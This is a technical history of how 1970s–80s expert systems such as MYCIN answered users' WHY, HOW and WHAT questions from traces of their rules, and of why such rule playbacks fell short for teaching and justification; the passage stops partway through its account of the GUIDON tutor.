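# What, Why and How: how expert systems explained their reasoning, and what became of the method

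## What was an expert system, and what did its users want explained?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge collected from human experts. Researchers wrote the classic ones between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, for jobs such as choosing a drug for a patient or adjusting its dose. The knowledge was entered by hand, one piece at a time. Many of these programs let users stop and ask why the program needed some fact, how it had reached a conclusion, or what information it held on a subject. These answers were much easier to produce than to make useful.

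### Rules, and the program that applies them

The best-documented expert system, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. In *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, its builders say an expert system must solve complex problems at an expert's level, have a design that people can understand, and be flexible enough to take in new knowledge easily. They divide such a program into two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and associations about the subject, and the inference engine is the general machinery that applies them to a particular case.

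Most of MYCIN's knowledge base consisted of rules, if-then statements that link conditions to a conclusion. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives one of them, RULE036, in both programming code and English. Paraphrased, the rule is that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides. The 1975 version had 200 such rules, according to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and the total had reached almost 500 by 1978.

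An engine can run rules in either direction. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. Backward chaining starts from a goal and looks for rules, and then for facts, that would settle it. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, has an example small enough to follow by hand. Dr Watson telephones his neighbour Mr Holmes to report that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Watson is a known practical joker, so Holmes thinks of ringing Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable. Three rules cover the case:

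- If Watson reports the alarm, then the alarm is sounding (0.5).
- If Mrs Gibbons reports the alarm, then the alarm is sounding (0.9).
- If the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary (0.99).

A backward-chaining engine would start with the goal of finding out whether there is a burglary. Only the burglary rule is relevant to that goal, so its condition, that the alarm is sounding, becomes a new goal. The Watson and Gibbons rules are relevant to the new goal, but no rule can establish whether either neighbour has called, so the engine displays a question for the user.

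*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* gives a practical reason for MYCIN's use of backward chaining. Its builders did not want to write software that could understand free English, or to teach doctors a special input language. With backward chaining, the program could ask the relevant questions and the doctor could usually answer in a word. A useful by-product was that almost every question came from a particular rule the engine was trying to apply, and MYCIN's explanation program used that link to construct its answers.

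### Adding up uncertain evidence

The numbers attached to the rules are certainty factors, MYCIN's measure of how strongly evidence supports or counts against a conclusion. They run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Facts have them too. When a rule has several conditions, the engine multiplies the lowest of their certainty factors by the rule's own. Suppose an organism is definitely Gram-negative, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and anaerobic with certainty 0.7. RULE036 then supports bacteroides with certainty 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

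Often more than one rule supports the same conclusion. If two rules contribute positive factors a and b, the combined factor is

a + b(1 − a)

The second piece of evidence closes a fraction b of the gap between a and certainty. If Holmes hears from both neighbours, the factor for the alarm is 0.5 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.95, whatever the order of the calls. Applying the burglary rule then gives 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Because no single uncertain rule could settle a question, MYCIN normally tried every rule relevant to a goal instead of stopping at the first success.

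Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. MYCIN originally kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted the second from the first. Its builders give an example in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* in which eight or nine supporting rules bring the total in favour to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 then cuts the result to 0.199. Because MYCIN disregarded factors below 0.2, one such rule could cancel any amount of support. Van Melle's revised formula, in use from about 1977, adds the two signed factors and divides by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes, which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

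A certainty factor, as Heckerman explains, measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief. It is not a probability, though it looks like one, because it does not give the resulting degree of belief. The formula for combining certainty factors also treats each piece of evidence as independent. If radio, television and newspapers all report that a disaster has killed thousands, the reports count as three pieces of support even if they share one source. Chains of rules can give wrong results too. Suppose Holmes's alarm is sensitive to earthquakes and the radio announces an earthquake. A rule linking earthquakes to the alarm raises the engine's figure for the alarm, and the burglary rule then raises its figure for burglary, although Holmes now has less reason to suspect a burglar than before.

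MYCIN's builders had noticed many of the scheme's weaknesses by early 1976. They kept it because the program made good decisions despite them and because experts had to supply only one number per rule. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks, which are diagrams of dependence based on ordinary probability theory. An explanation that repeats the original scheme's arithmetic also repeats its mistakes.

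### Why MYCIN's builders thought doctors would want reasons

MYCIN began in 1972 as a collaboration between Stanford's medical school and its computer scientists. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote the first version for his doctoral dissertation. The program advised doctors on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give. It covered blood infections at first and later also meningitis. Identifying an organism in the laboratory usually took 24 to 48 hours or more, and a very ill patient could not wait that long, so the doctor had to choose drugs on partial evidence. In one sample consultation, van Melle shows MYCIN collecting facts about a 55-year-old man with a positive blood culture. After some fifty questions, it listed four likely organisms and recommended gentamicin, a single drug that covered all four.

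Physicians needed such advice. The builders cite a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 340 patients in a community hospital who were receiving antibiotics or similar drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of the treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational.

Despite this need, doctors had tended to turn down earlier decision-making programs. The Stanford group writes in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that this was because physicians seemed to prefer a tool to an "all-knowing" machine that "states its conclusions as dogma without justifying them." Two of the group's seven prerequisites for acceptance concern explanation. The program should give enough of its reasoning for the doctor to decide whether to follow its advice, and it should respond to simple questions about specific inferences. The other five are that the program be useful, usable, educational,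 able to learn and easy to modify.

Behind this lay a point about responsibility. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* the group observes that physicians answer morally and legally for what they do, so they have to understand a consultant's recommendation well enough to stand behind it. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who worked on medical programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had influenced them greatly. Gorry argued that a program must give its reasons in terms a physician can understand. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, open with the general form of the claim: a program that models an expert is more likely to win acceptance if it can explain itself. ("Production" is another word for a rule.)

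The builders acknowledged that this was a hunch at the time, and that their early picture of doctors rested largely on their own intuitions and on observing what had gone wrong with earlier systems. Their formal survey of physicians, which bore the hunch out, came years later. Acceptance was not their only motive. The first command for displaying a rule was Shortliffe's debugging aid, and the group's later list of reasons for wanting explanations also includes understanding the knowledge base and educating its users.

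### The questions people asked

William Swartout used a different program, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, to find out which reasons doctors wanted. Pauker, Silverman and Gorry had developed it at MIT. Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the margin between a helpful dose and a poisonous one is small and varies from patient to patient. The program calculated a dose, lowered it for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug, and adjusted it again after the doctor reported how the patient responded.

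In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) reports that medical students and fellows ran the program in the spring of 1979 and asked questions aloud as they occurred to them. Swartout sat with them, tried to answer, and taped and transcribed the exchanges. The transcripts contained three kinds of question.

Some questions were about the program's method. One user asked, "How do you calculate your body store goal?" and remarked that the figure was a little lower than expected. The body store goal was roughly the amount of the drug that the program aimed to have in the body. The existing explanation routines could answer the question by translating the relevant code into English.

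Other users wanted a justification. One read the recommendations and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout answered that the patient was facing surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The routines could not have produced this answer, because the programmers knew the medical reason but had never needed to write it into the code.

The remaining kind of question came from confusion about terms. The program displayed the question "IS THE RENAL FUNCTION STABLE?" about a patient whose kidneys were working abnormally but no worse than before. A user could wonder whether that counted as stable, and Swartout said it did. The program's reasoning was not at fault, but a user who guessed wrong could have entered a false fact.

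Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, and the paper gives no count of participants or questions. The trials are good evidence that people ask such questions while running a consulting program, but they cannot show how often each kind comes up, whether users of other programs would ask the same ones, or whether printed answers would have satisfied anyone as well as a person sitting beside them did.

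### How, Why and What

The three kinds of question correspond loosely to three words: How for method, Why for justification, and What for meaning. Users could type WHY and HOW as commands in MYCIN, and designers kept using those words for decades. The three labels are convenient, but each covers several different requests.

| Word | What the user may want | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How | The general method | How does the Digitalis Advisor check for sensitivity due to calcium? |
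| How | The steps in this case | How did MYCIN establish that this culture came from a sterile source? |
| Why | The purpose of a question on the screen | Why does the program need the calcium level? |
| Why | The grounds for an action | Why lower the dose before surgery? |
| Why | The reason for rejecting an alternative | Why did MYCIN rule out streptococcus? |
| What | The meaning of a term | What counts as stable renal function? |
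| What | A fact in the knowledge base | What are the nonsterile sites of the body? |
| What | The conclusion so far | What is the likely identity of this organism? |

The question "why?" caused the most trouble. When the Digitalis Advisor asked for a patient's blood calcium, the user could type "why?" and the program would list its goals: it was beginning therapy, one step in that was to check sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This explained the purpose of the program's question, but a doctor who wanted to know why calcium should affect the dose would not find out. The reply left out the medical fact that high calcium, like digitalis, makes it more likely that parts of the heart other than its normal pacemaker will start setting the rhythm.

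The wording of a question doesn't always show what the user wants to know. The user who asked how the program calculated its goal had expected a higher number, and may have wanted to know what had lowered it more than to see the whole calculation. The Stanford group, reviewing MYCIN's poor answers in 1979 and 1980, found simple questions that could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew, what patient data the program already had and what had been said earlier in the conversation.

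### First and second generation

By the end of the 1980s researchers were sorting expert systems into generations. Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, describe the first generation by its limitations. A first-generation system applies one method of reasoning to every case, usually one suited to routine cases. It does badly on rare cases and cannot recognise a case outside its field. In their example, a program for managing breast cancer might carry on unchanged after the patient had also developed lung cancer. Large collections of rules are also hard to change safely, because the rules interact in ways that nobody has written down.

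Explanation is on their list too. They write that first-generation explanations are "just rule playbacks", which can be no better than the rules themselves. The order of a rule's conditions may hide a strategy, and the reason the rule is correct is usually missing. They thought the remedy was to make systems "deeper", though they concede that nobody had an agreed definition of a deep system. They propose first working out why the older systems fail and then designing for all the failures together, because fixing them one at a time tends to produce local and fragile solutions.

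A second-generation system is one whose designers represent strategy, causes or the program's own design separately, instead of leaving them implicit in uniform rules, as earlier systems did. The distinction is based on design and not strictly on date. In 1981, eight years before Keravnou and Washbrook's article, Swartout was already describing a program that stored a record of how its code had come about. The Digitalis Advisor of the 1979 trials was not built from rules like MYCIN's, but it belongs with the first generation here because its explanations also came straight from the code and the trace of its execution.

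By 1993 the label was standard enough to be the title of a 764-page collection, *Second Generation Expert Systems*, edited by David, Krivine and Simmons (1993). The editors present the field as an effort to overcome the drawbacks of the first generation. They give the explanation of reasoning a separate section, with a chapter by Swartout and Johanna Moore.

The second generation of expert systems kept the first generation's question words, How, Why and What, but a program had to contain more knowledge to answer them. In *Explanations in knowledge systems*, Swartout, Paris and Moore describe a framework for building expert systems that was meant to support three kinds of explanation: justifications of the system's actions, accounts of its general problem-solving strategies, and descriptions of its terminology. When Swartout's students asked the old Digitalis Advisor for justifications and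 descriptions of terminology in 1979, it could not supply them.

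## How did MYCIN answer What, Why and How questions?

MYCIN needed little extra knowledge to answer questions about its own reasoning. Its explanation program used the rules that produced the medical advice and a record of how the engine had applied them to the patient. This record, called a rule trace, contains the goals the engine pursued, the rules it tried and the conclusion each rule produced. An answer that puts part of the trace into English is called a trace explanation.

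The method began as a debugging tool. The group wrote MYCIN in LISP, and Shortliffe's original command, RULE, printed the LISP form of the rule the engine was working on. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members agreed at weekly meetings that the same rule in English would help justify a question to a physician, so they built a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, the translated rule was the only explanation the program gave.

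Over the next two years Randall Davis changed the command's name to WHY, made the engine keep a record of its work and added a companion command, HOW. Shortliffe also wrote a routine that accepted English questions once MYCIN had given its advice. He did not want to do research on language understanding, so he took a suggestion from Ken Colby, whose program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient in typed conversation. Colby thought that existing methods such as keyword search would be enough for a subject with such a small vocabulary. Carlisle Scott then expanded the routine as a master's project.

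### Turning a rule into English

To explain itself, a program must be able to read its own rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revision of their 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues compare two ways to arrange this. Programmers can store a description with every rule, which means writing another for each new rule, or they can describe the parts from which all the rules are made. MYCIN's builders chose the second way. In 1977 MYCIN had about 400 rules, all written with a library of only 60 primitive functions, and the builders gave each function a template with blanks to fill.

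RULE009 is a short example. Its first condition in LISP is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. SAME is the primitive function, and CNTXT stands for whichever organism the engine is considering, so the English version is that the organism's Gram stain is negative. The second condition, built in the same way, is that the organism is a coccus, meaning a round bacterium. The rule's action is:

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

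The template for CONCLUDE gives the role of each item in that line:

| Slot | In RULE009 | What the slot holds |
|---|---|---|
| CNTXT | The current organism | The object of the conclusion |
| PARM | IDENTITY | The attribute |
| VALU | NEISSERIA | The value of that attribute |
| TALLY | Worked out during the case | How certain the conditions are |
| CF | 800 | The rule's certainty factor, in thousandths |

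The translator turns this into a statement that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is Neisseria. The wording depends on the certainty factor. In the published examples, 1.0 gives "definite", 0.8 and 0.9 give "strongly suggestive", 0.6 gives "suggestive", and 0.3 or less gives "weakly suggestive".

The templates also made rules searchable. MYCIN kept two lists for each attribute, one of the rules that used it as a condition and one of the rules that drew conclusions about it. To find every rule that could identify an organism as Neisseria, the explanation program took the second list for IDENTITY and kept the rules with NEISSERIA in the VALU slot.

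For the inference engine, however, the group wrote a set of routines, called "specialists", instead of trying to make MYCIN read the engine's code. Each routine could answer one type of question, and the programmers built into it the information about the engine that it needed. Almost any change to how the engine worked therefore meant rewriting the explanation routines as well, as Davis (1980) points out in *Explanation*.

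### The history tree

MYCIN's rule trace is called the history tree. Each node represents a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1, and records whether the engine pursued it by asking a question, trying rules, or both. For each rule, the node also records whether it succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule creates a new goal, the node for that goal becomes a child of the node where the rule was tried.

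Scott and colleagues draw part of one tree. At the top is the identity of ORGANISM-1, which the engine had pursued through question 7 and a series of rules, among them RULE009, which failed, and RULE003, which succeeded. Below it are two further goals. One is the Gram stain, settled by question 11. The other is the organism's category, or family, which RULE037 settled. RULE037 in turn needed to know whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and question 15 supplied that. (The diagram marks RULE009 as failing on its first condition. The organism was a Gram-negative rod, so the second condition must be the one that failed.)

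Davis describes a design in which the builder picks the smallest event worth explaining, makes the engine record every such event, chooses a framework in which the record will make sense, and writes a program to interpret the record within that framework. For MYCIN, the event was the use of one rule, and the framework was the tree of goals, which backward chaining produces anyway.

The group first had to make a delicate decision about how much detail an explanation should give. A chess program that explained a move by reporting that it "picked the best choice" would give too little, and one that listed operations on the computer's registers would give far too much. Davis argued that a MYCIN rule gave about the right amount because human experts had written the rules to organize their own knowledge. He thought a program that diagnosed by Bayes' theorem would have nothing a physician could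 follow if someone interrupted it in the middle of a calculation. Davis said the group had not tried to prove any of this formally.

### WHY and HOW, step by step

A user could type WHY whenever MYCIN displayed a question. The program then went through these steps:

1. Restate the user's WHY as a full sentence. The word has several possible meanings, and the restatement lets the user see which one the program will answer.
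2. Find the rule that needs the missing fact, and the goal one level up that the rule serves. Print that higher goal.
3. Check the rule's conditions against the facts collected so far. Print the conditions already established, then the ones still outstanding.
4. Print the rule's conclusion about the higher goal, followed by any other conclusions it draws.
5. If the user types WHY again, start from the higher goal and repeat.

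MYCIN answered HOW questions by moving down the tree instead of up. It numbered each item in its answers, and the user typed HOW with one of the numbers. If the item was an established fact, the program looked up its node and printed either the rules that had supported it, with their certainty factors, or the number of the question the user had answered to establish it. If the item was a goal the engine was still pursuing, the program listed the rules already used, the one in use and those still to come. If the item was a rule, the program printed it with the facts it had used or would need.

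At question 15, MYCIN asked whether the patient's infection with ORGANISM-1 was hospital-acquired, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. The organism was already known to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. An "also" line added weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The reply ended with the rule's name, RULE037.

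When the doctor typed WHY again, the program explained that it was trying to determine the organism's category so that it could use RULE003 to identify the organism. It had already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source, a part of the body that normally has no bacteria. If the organism also matched at least one member of its category on certain properties, there would be strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that each matching member was its identity. After two commands, the doctor could see that the plan was to use the place of infection to find the family, then use the family to find the species.

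The doctor then went down the tree with HOW questions. With HOW 1.3, the doctor asked how the program had established that the organism was facultative. RULE027 had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic, so the program accepted facultative. With HOW 1.1, the doctor asked the same about the Gram stain, and the program replied "You said so" and referred to question 11.

Davis prints a variant of the HOW 1.3 exchange in which the evidence conflicts. RULE027 again gives 0.8 for facultative, but RULE033 gives 0.2 against it. MYCIN's original formula subtracts the second from the first, so the program reports a total of 0.6. Van Melle's revised formula would give (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. The doctor sees the contributing rules and the total, but not the formula that combines them.

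The doctor never learns from the exchange why one family of bacteria is a more likely cause when the infection was caught outside hospital, because the rules did not contain the reason.

### When a plain WHY or HOW was not enough

Some chains of rules were long and included trivial steps. RULE140, for instance, concludes that a Gram-positive, rod-shaped organism is a Gram-positive rod. Davis let the user skip such steps by putting a number after WHY. The whole path from the current question to the top of the tree counted as 10 units, so WHY 4 climbed four-tenths of the way in one answer. In Davis's example, WHY 4 goes straight from whether the laboratory found a significant number of organisms to which organisms the treatment should cover, skipping two goals in between. The EXPLAIN command covered the same part of the path in smaller steps.

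Davis measured the length of each step as the negative logarithm of the rule's certainty factor. A rule with factor 1, which is usually a definition, has zero length, and a rule with factor 0.3 is about eleven times as long as one with factor 0.9. Davis intended the measure to let users adjust how much reasoning an explanation covered. He did not claim that it was sound, since certainty factors are not probabilities and the formula ignored what the user already knew.

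A rule's conditions could also be hard to interpret. One rule required that the organism's category be "not known with certainty", and a user asked HOW MYCIN would establish that. MYCIN replied that it was using RULE085 and that RULE084 had already given enterobacteriaceae a certainty factor of 0.8. It also listed two rules that might help later, leaving out any that the known facts already excluded. Finally, it printed the test for the condition, which would hold if some category finished with a certainty factor of at least 0.2 but below 1. Davis added this test to the explanation because MYCIN's stock phrases were often unclear.

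A few questions did not come from rules. When a doctor mentioned a culture, the engine immediately displayed a question about the site of the sample, because clinicians are used to presenting such details first. There was no rule for WHY to display, so Davis wrote a special reply describing the site as one of two standard facts about any culture and rating its usefulness by the number of rules that used it. The site was rated "very important" for the organism's identity, because many of those rules drew conclusions about identity, and "significant" for contamination, because fewer rules dealt with it.

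Another special reply dealt with inferences the user might not notice. A doctor who had entered "blood" could later read that the culture came from a normally sterile site and ask how the program had established that. Saying only that the conclusion came from the doctor's own answer would be true but unhelpful, so the program also listed the sites it treated as sterile.

These repairs followed from Davis's priorities, which were accuracy first, then comprehensibility, then convenience. He wrote of resisting the desire to "dress things up just a bit". Researchers now call this kind of accuracy fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches what the system did. However, WHY and HOW could be accurate only about what the trace contained. They could not explain much of MYCIN's choice of drugs, because the part that limited the number of drugs and their side effects ran in ordinary LISP code.

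### Asking in English

The WHY and HOW commands let the user follow the reasoning behind the question on the screen. The user could also type other questions in English, during the consultation or after it. Scott and colleagues call the part of MYCIN that answered these the general question answerer, and they describe its language techniques as crude. It worked in five steps, which they illustrate with the question "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" A contaminant is a stray organism that got into the sample by accident.

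1. **Reduce the words.** A dictionary of about 1,400 words maps each word to a standard synonym, so "decide" becomes "conclude". If a word is missing, the program looks for its root.
2. **Classify the question.** The program compares the reduced words with about 50 patterns. "When do you conclude" marks a request for rules, and the words after it describe what those rules should conclude.
3. **Collect clues.** Each word points, strongly or weakly, to attributes in the knowledge base. Here "when" points to several dates and durations, including the time of infection, which gets a weight of 1. "Contaminant" points to the attribute of that name with a weight of 4.
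4. **Keep the strongest clues.** The dates drop out. The program is now looking for rules with any conditions at all and a conclusion about contamination.
5. **Find and print the rules.** Ten rules qualify. The program lists their numbers, and the user picks the ones to read.

A small vocabulary made this workable. When a word was ambiguous, the program could use a second word to interpret it. For example, "PMN", a type of white blood cell, could refer to a count in the blood or in the fluid around the brain and spine (CSF). The program chose the CSF count only if the question also contained "CSF".

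The system had no memory of the conversation, so every question had to be complete in itself. To ask about the patient, the user had to name the object, as in "How do you know that ORGANISM-1 is E. coli?" Without a name, the program treated the question as a general one about the knowledge base. It also could not compare two answers, so a doctor who wanted to know whether ORGANISM-1 and ORGANISM-2 were the same species had to ask for the identity of each and compare them.

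MYCIN also distinguished general from particular "why" questions. If the user asked why MYCIN asks whether a patient has a fever of unknown origin, the program searched its whole knowledge base and printed RULE180, which uses the fever as one of five signs of a heart infection. If the user instead typed the WHY command while MYCIN's question was on the screen, the program showed the rule it was trying for that patient.

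For some general questions, MYCIN could do more than list rules. When a user asked how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the answer began with a summary of the relevant rules, which generally used the site of the culture, the Gram stain and the organism's shape, with the last two tending to appear together. Five rule numbers followed. TEIRESIAS, the program Davis wrote for inspecting and extending MYCIN's knowledge, found such patterns automatically by comparing the rules.

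### What questions

Questions about what the system held or had concluded needed the least reasoning. The program looked in a different place for each kind:

| What the user wanted | Example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A value in this case | Is ORGANISM-1 a streptococcus? | The conclusions about this patient |
| A stored fact | What are the nonsterile sites? | The lists and tables in the knowledge base |
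| A rule's contribution | What did rule 295 tell you about ORGANISM-1? | The history tree |

MYCIN answered the streptococcus question with "No" and listed eight identities with their certainty factors, from E. coli at 0.74 down to salmonella at 0.02. Most of the stored facts were short lists, though some included rankings. When asked about treating one form of bacterial blood infection, MYCIN listed six drugs in order of effectiveness, from penicillin (0.91) to tetracycline (0.4). Rule 295 had concluded that the organism was *Haemophilus influenzae*. The answer gave the resulting certainty, 0.25, and the number of the last question asked before the rule took effect, 36, which a doctor could use to find the right place in a printout of the session.

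None of these "what" questions asked for the meaning of a term. MYCIN could list the sterile sites, but it had no general way to define a word. Swartout, Paris and Moore's later framework, EES, provided one.

### "Why didn't you ...?"

Doctors also want to know why a consultant has rejected something. MYCIN had no stored reasons for rejecting a diagnosis, so the program worked backwards. It found every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion, then checked the history tree to see what had stopped each one. Scott and colleagues' examples contain at least five obstacles:

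- **A condition was already false.** A user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. Only RULE033 could have suggested it, and that rule requires a coccus. The organism was definitely a rod.
- **A condition proved false on trial.** RULE159, about contamination, required some suspicion of a *Corynebacterium* species, and there was none.
- **Nothing called for the rule.** RULE109 also concerned contamination, and the engine had never needed to find out whether ORGANISM-1 was a contaminant.
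- **The answer was already certain.** RULE178 could have shown that the culture came from a sterile source, but the engine had already established that.
- **The rule would have led in a circle.** To find the organism's identity the engine needed its aerobicity, and for that it needed the category. RULE112 could supply the category, but only from the identity.

In the streptococcus example, the engine had not tried the rule. Davis (1979), in *Background*, explains that the engine previewed each rule's conditions before trying the rule. If the known facts already made one condition false, the rule was bound to fail, so the engine skipped it without looking for the other facts. This spared the doctor pointless questions, but a failed rule in a MYCIN explanation may therefore have several other conditions that the engine never checked.

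MYCIN explained its reasoning in small pieces. One user asked whether it had found out about a blood count, and it replied that only RULE109 would have needed it. The user asked about RULE109 and learned that MYCIN had never considered whether the organism was a contaminant. When the user asked why not, MYCIN listed six rules. One of them, RULE159, led to *Corynebacterium*, and a last question confirmed that this was not among the organism's possible identities. Scott and colleagues concede that the first answer "was not really complete in itself". To get the full explanation, a doctor needed the patience to make five requests and the judgement to choose the right rule each time.

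MYCIN could handle questions based on false assumptions. If a user asked why it hadn't concluded that ORGANISM-1 was E. coli when it had, MYCIN explained how it had reached that conclusion.

### Finding a missing rule

Explanations of failure also helped the people who maintained the rules. Davis demonstrated this by deleting one rule from the knowledge base and running the case of a 34-year-old man with a blood infection caught outside hospital. After asking 27 questions, MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. Davis, playing the expert, told TEIRESIAS that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing and that *Pseudomonas* did not belong.

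TEIRESIAS dealt with the wrong inclusion first, because the group had found that the bug behind an unwanted answer often caused other faults. It displayed RULE184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. Davis typed HOW for that condition. HOW answers left out failed rules in ordinary consultations but included them during debugging, and this one listed two. One, RULE050, had failed only because it was limited to infections acquired in hospital. The knowledge base had no rule for the same organism acquired elsewhere, which is the situation RULE037 covers in the exchange about question 15. Davis then began to enter a new rule.

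The session shows that a user can trace a wrong diagnosis to a gap in the rules in a few steps using the commands. But the person looking for the gap had created it, so the session is weak evidence of how quickly a physician would find an unknown one.

### How much did each rule count?

MYCIN gave its fullest answers when a conclusion rested on several rules. When a user asked how it knew that ORGANISM-1 was E. coli, the program printed three rules with a running total of certainty beside each, and added that the user had suggested E. coli in answer to question 9, with a certainty of 0.3.

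The running totals are not the rules' own contributions, but a reader can recover those by running the combining formula, a + b(1 − a), backwards. If the total was a before a rule took effect and c afterwards, the rule's own contribution is

b = (c − a) ÷ (1 − a)

For RULE084, which raised the total from 0.47 to 0.55, this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.15. For RULE003, which raised it from 0.55 to 0.74, it gives 0.19 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.42.

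RULE021, the first on the list, is harder to work out, because the answer does not make clear where the user's own 0.3 entered the sum. MYCIN's final figure for E. coli was 0.74, the same as the last running total. If the 0.3 had come in at the end, the figure would have been about 0.82. So either the total already included it before RULE021 took effect, or MYCIN did not count it. If it was included, RULE021 contributed (0.47 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.24:

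| Evidence | Last question before it | Running total | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's answer to question 9 | – | 0.30, if counted | 0.30 |
| RULE021 | 20 | 0.47 | about 0.24 |
| RULE084 | 22 | 0.55 | about 0.15 |
| RULE003 | 24 | 0.74 | about 0.42 |

If MYCIN counted the doctor's own guess, part of the certainty it reported came from that guess. The last rule on the list was then the strongest evidence, and RULE021 was weaker than the guess. A doctor reading the answer would still naturally take RULE021 for the main evidence, because it comes first and seems to raise the total from 0 to 0.47.

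MYCIN calculated a rule's contribution by multiplying the rule's strength by the certainty of its weakest condition. RULE003 has a strength of 0.9 in the exchange about question 15. If it had the same strength here, its weakest condition had a certainty of only about 0.47. The answer did not show which condition that was, so the doctor would have had to ask about them one at a time.

### From MYCIN to commercial shells

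The WHY and HOW procedures need rules that a translator can read, a tree of goals, and an English phrase for each attribute. Because the procedures themselves contain nothing about medicine, the Stanford group could reuse them in EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's engine without the medical knowledge. Builders could fill it with rules on another subject. A system supplied without a knowledge base is called a shell. According to *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, the main change was a shift of attention from the people who use expert systems to the people who build them, and much of what users saw stayed the same. This included the explanation features, which *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes as "relatively unchanged".

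Tong wrote in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990) that almost all commercial expert system shells had adopted MYCIN's type of trace explanation. Most of them added only canned text, sentences that the builder wrote in advance and attached to a rule or variable.

Tong wanted to know how much a trace could explain without further knowledge, and tried the method on JEMAH, a rule-based translation system, here translating English into Malay. When a user picked the Malay word "menggerakkan", the system showed that it came from "activate" and listed the grammar rules applied at each stage, with a line of canned text for each. Because the system kept a snapshot after every step, the user could also go back, change a value and rerun the translation from there, which answered a "what if" question. The method worked outside medicine and without backward chaining, but its answers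 were still lists of the rules applied.

Expert system shells seem to have copied MYCIN's commands, but not everything those commands could do. *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, by Fennel and Johannes, says that systems usually answered "how" with a trace of the rules and "why" with an English version of the rule that needed the information. It also reports a 1989 proposal for improvements, which included the question "How could you find out?" MYCIN's HOW had already answered a version of that question in the 1970s by listing the rules MYCIN had yet to try.

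The meanings of these question words changed over time. *Explanation*, a page of notes from the University of Texas that shares its title with Davis's chapter, describes EMYCIN-style systems in which "why" asks about a conclusion. The program answers with the rules whose conditions hold with a certainty above 0.2, which is much closer to MYCIN's HOW. For "why not", it reports the first condition whose certainty falls below 0.2.

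Of the three questions, "what" changed the most. MYCIN's users could ask "what" questions about a patient, a stored fact or a rule's contribution, and the program needed a dictionary, patterns and a set of specialist routines to answer them. In the commercial shells that Tong describes, users could ask "what" only to see the current variable or rule. Shortliffe's RULE command already showed the current rule in 1973.

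## What could a trace of the rules not explain?

Before most commercial shells offered MYCIN's kind of trace explanation, William Clancey of the Stanford group had found that students could learn little from it. He joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and his thesis project was GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. GUIDON was running by early 1979.

In a GUIDON session the student plays the consultant. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes how the program presents a sick patient in general terms and leaves the student to ask for further facts and propose a diagnosis. The program compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's for the same case, then comments, offers help or sets a quiz question. GUIDON's medical knowledge came from MYCIN's rules, which numbered about 450 by then. Clancey added around 200 rules about teaching,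 such as when to interrupt and which fact to mention next.

According to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, the group at first believed that MYCIN's rules and tables contained all the medical knowledge a tutor would need, and that only teaching skill was missing. In August 1978, John Brown, who had built a tutor for electronic troubleshooting, asked them what expertise GUIDON was supposed to teach. The group's paraphrase of his question ends, "What makes a rule click?"

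### A reasonable guess, marked wrong

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, calls one exchange pivotal. A student suggested that *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing a 34-year-old patient's infection and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule linking ages 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*.

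MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so the engine had drawn no conclusion and GUIDON treated the age as irrelevant. Nothing in the rule marked age as the evidence and the other conditions as background. RULE535, which links alcoholism to another organism, *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, requires the patient to be over 17, but only to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. A program that reads the rules cannot distinguish between these two uses of age.

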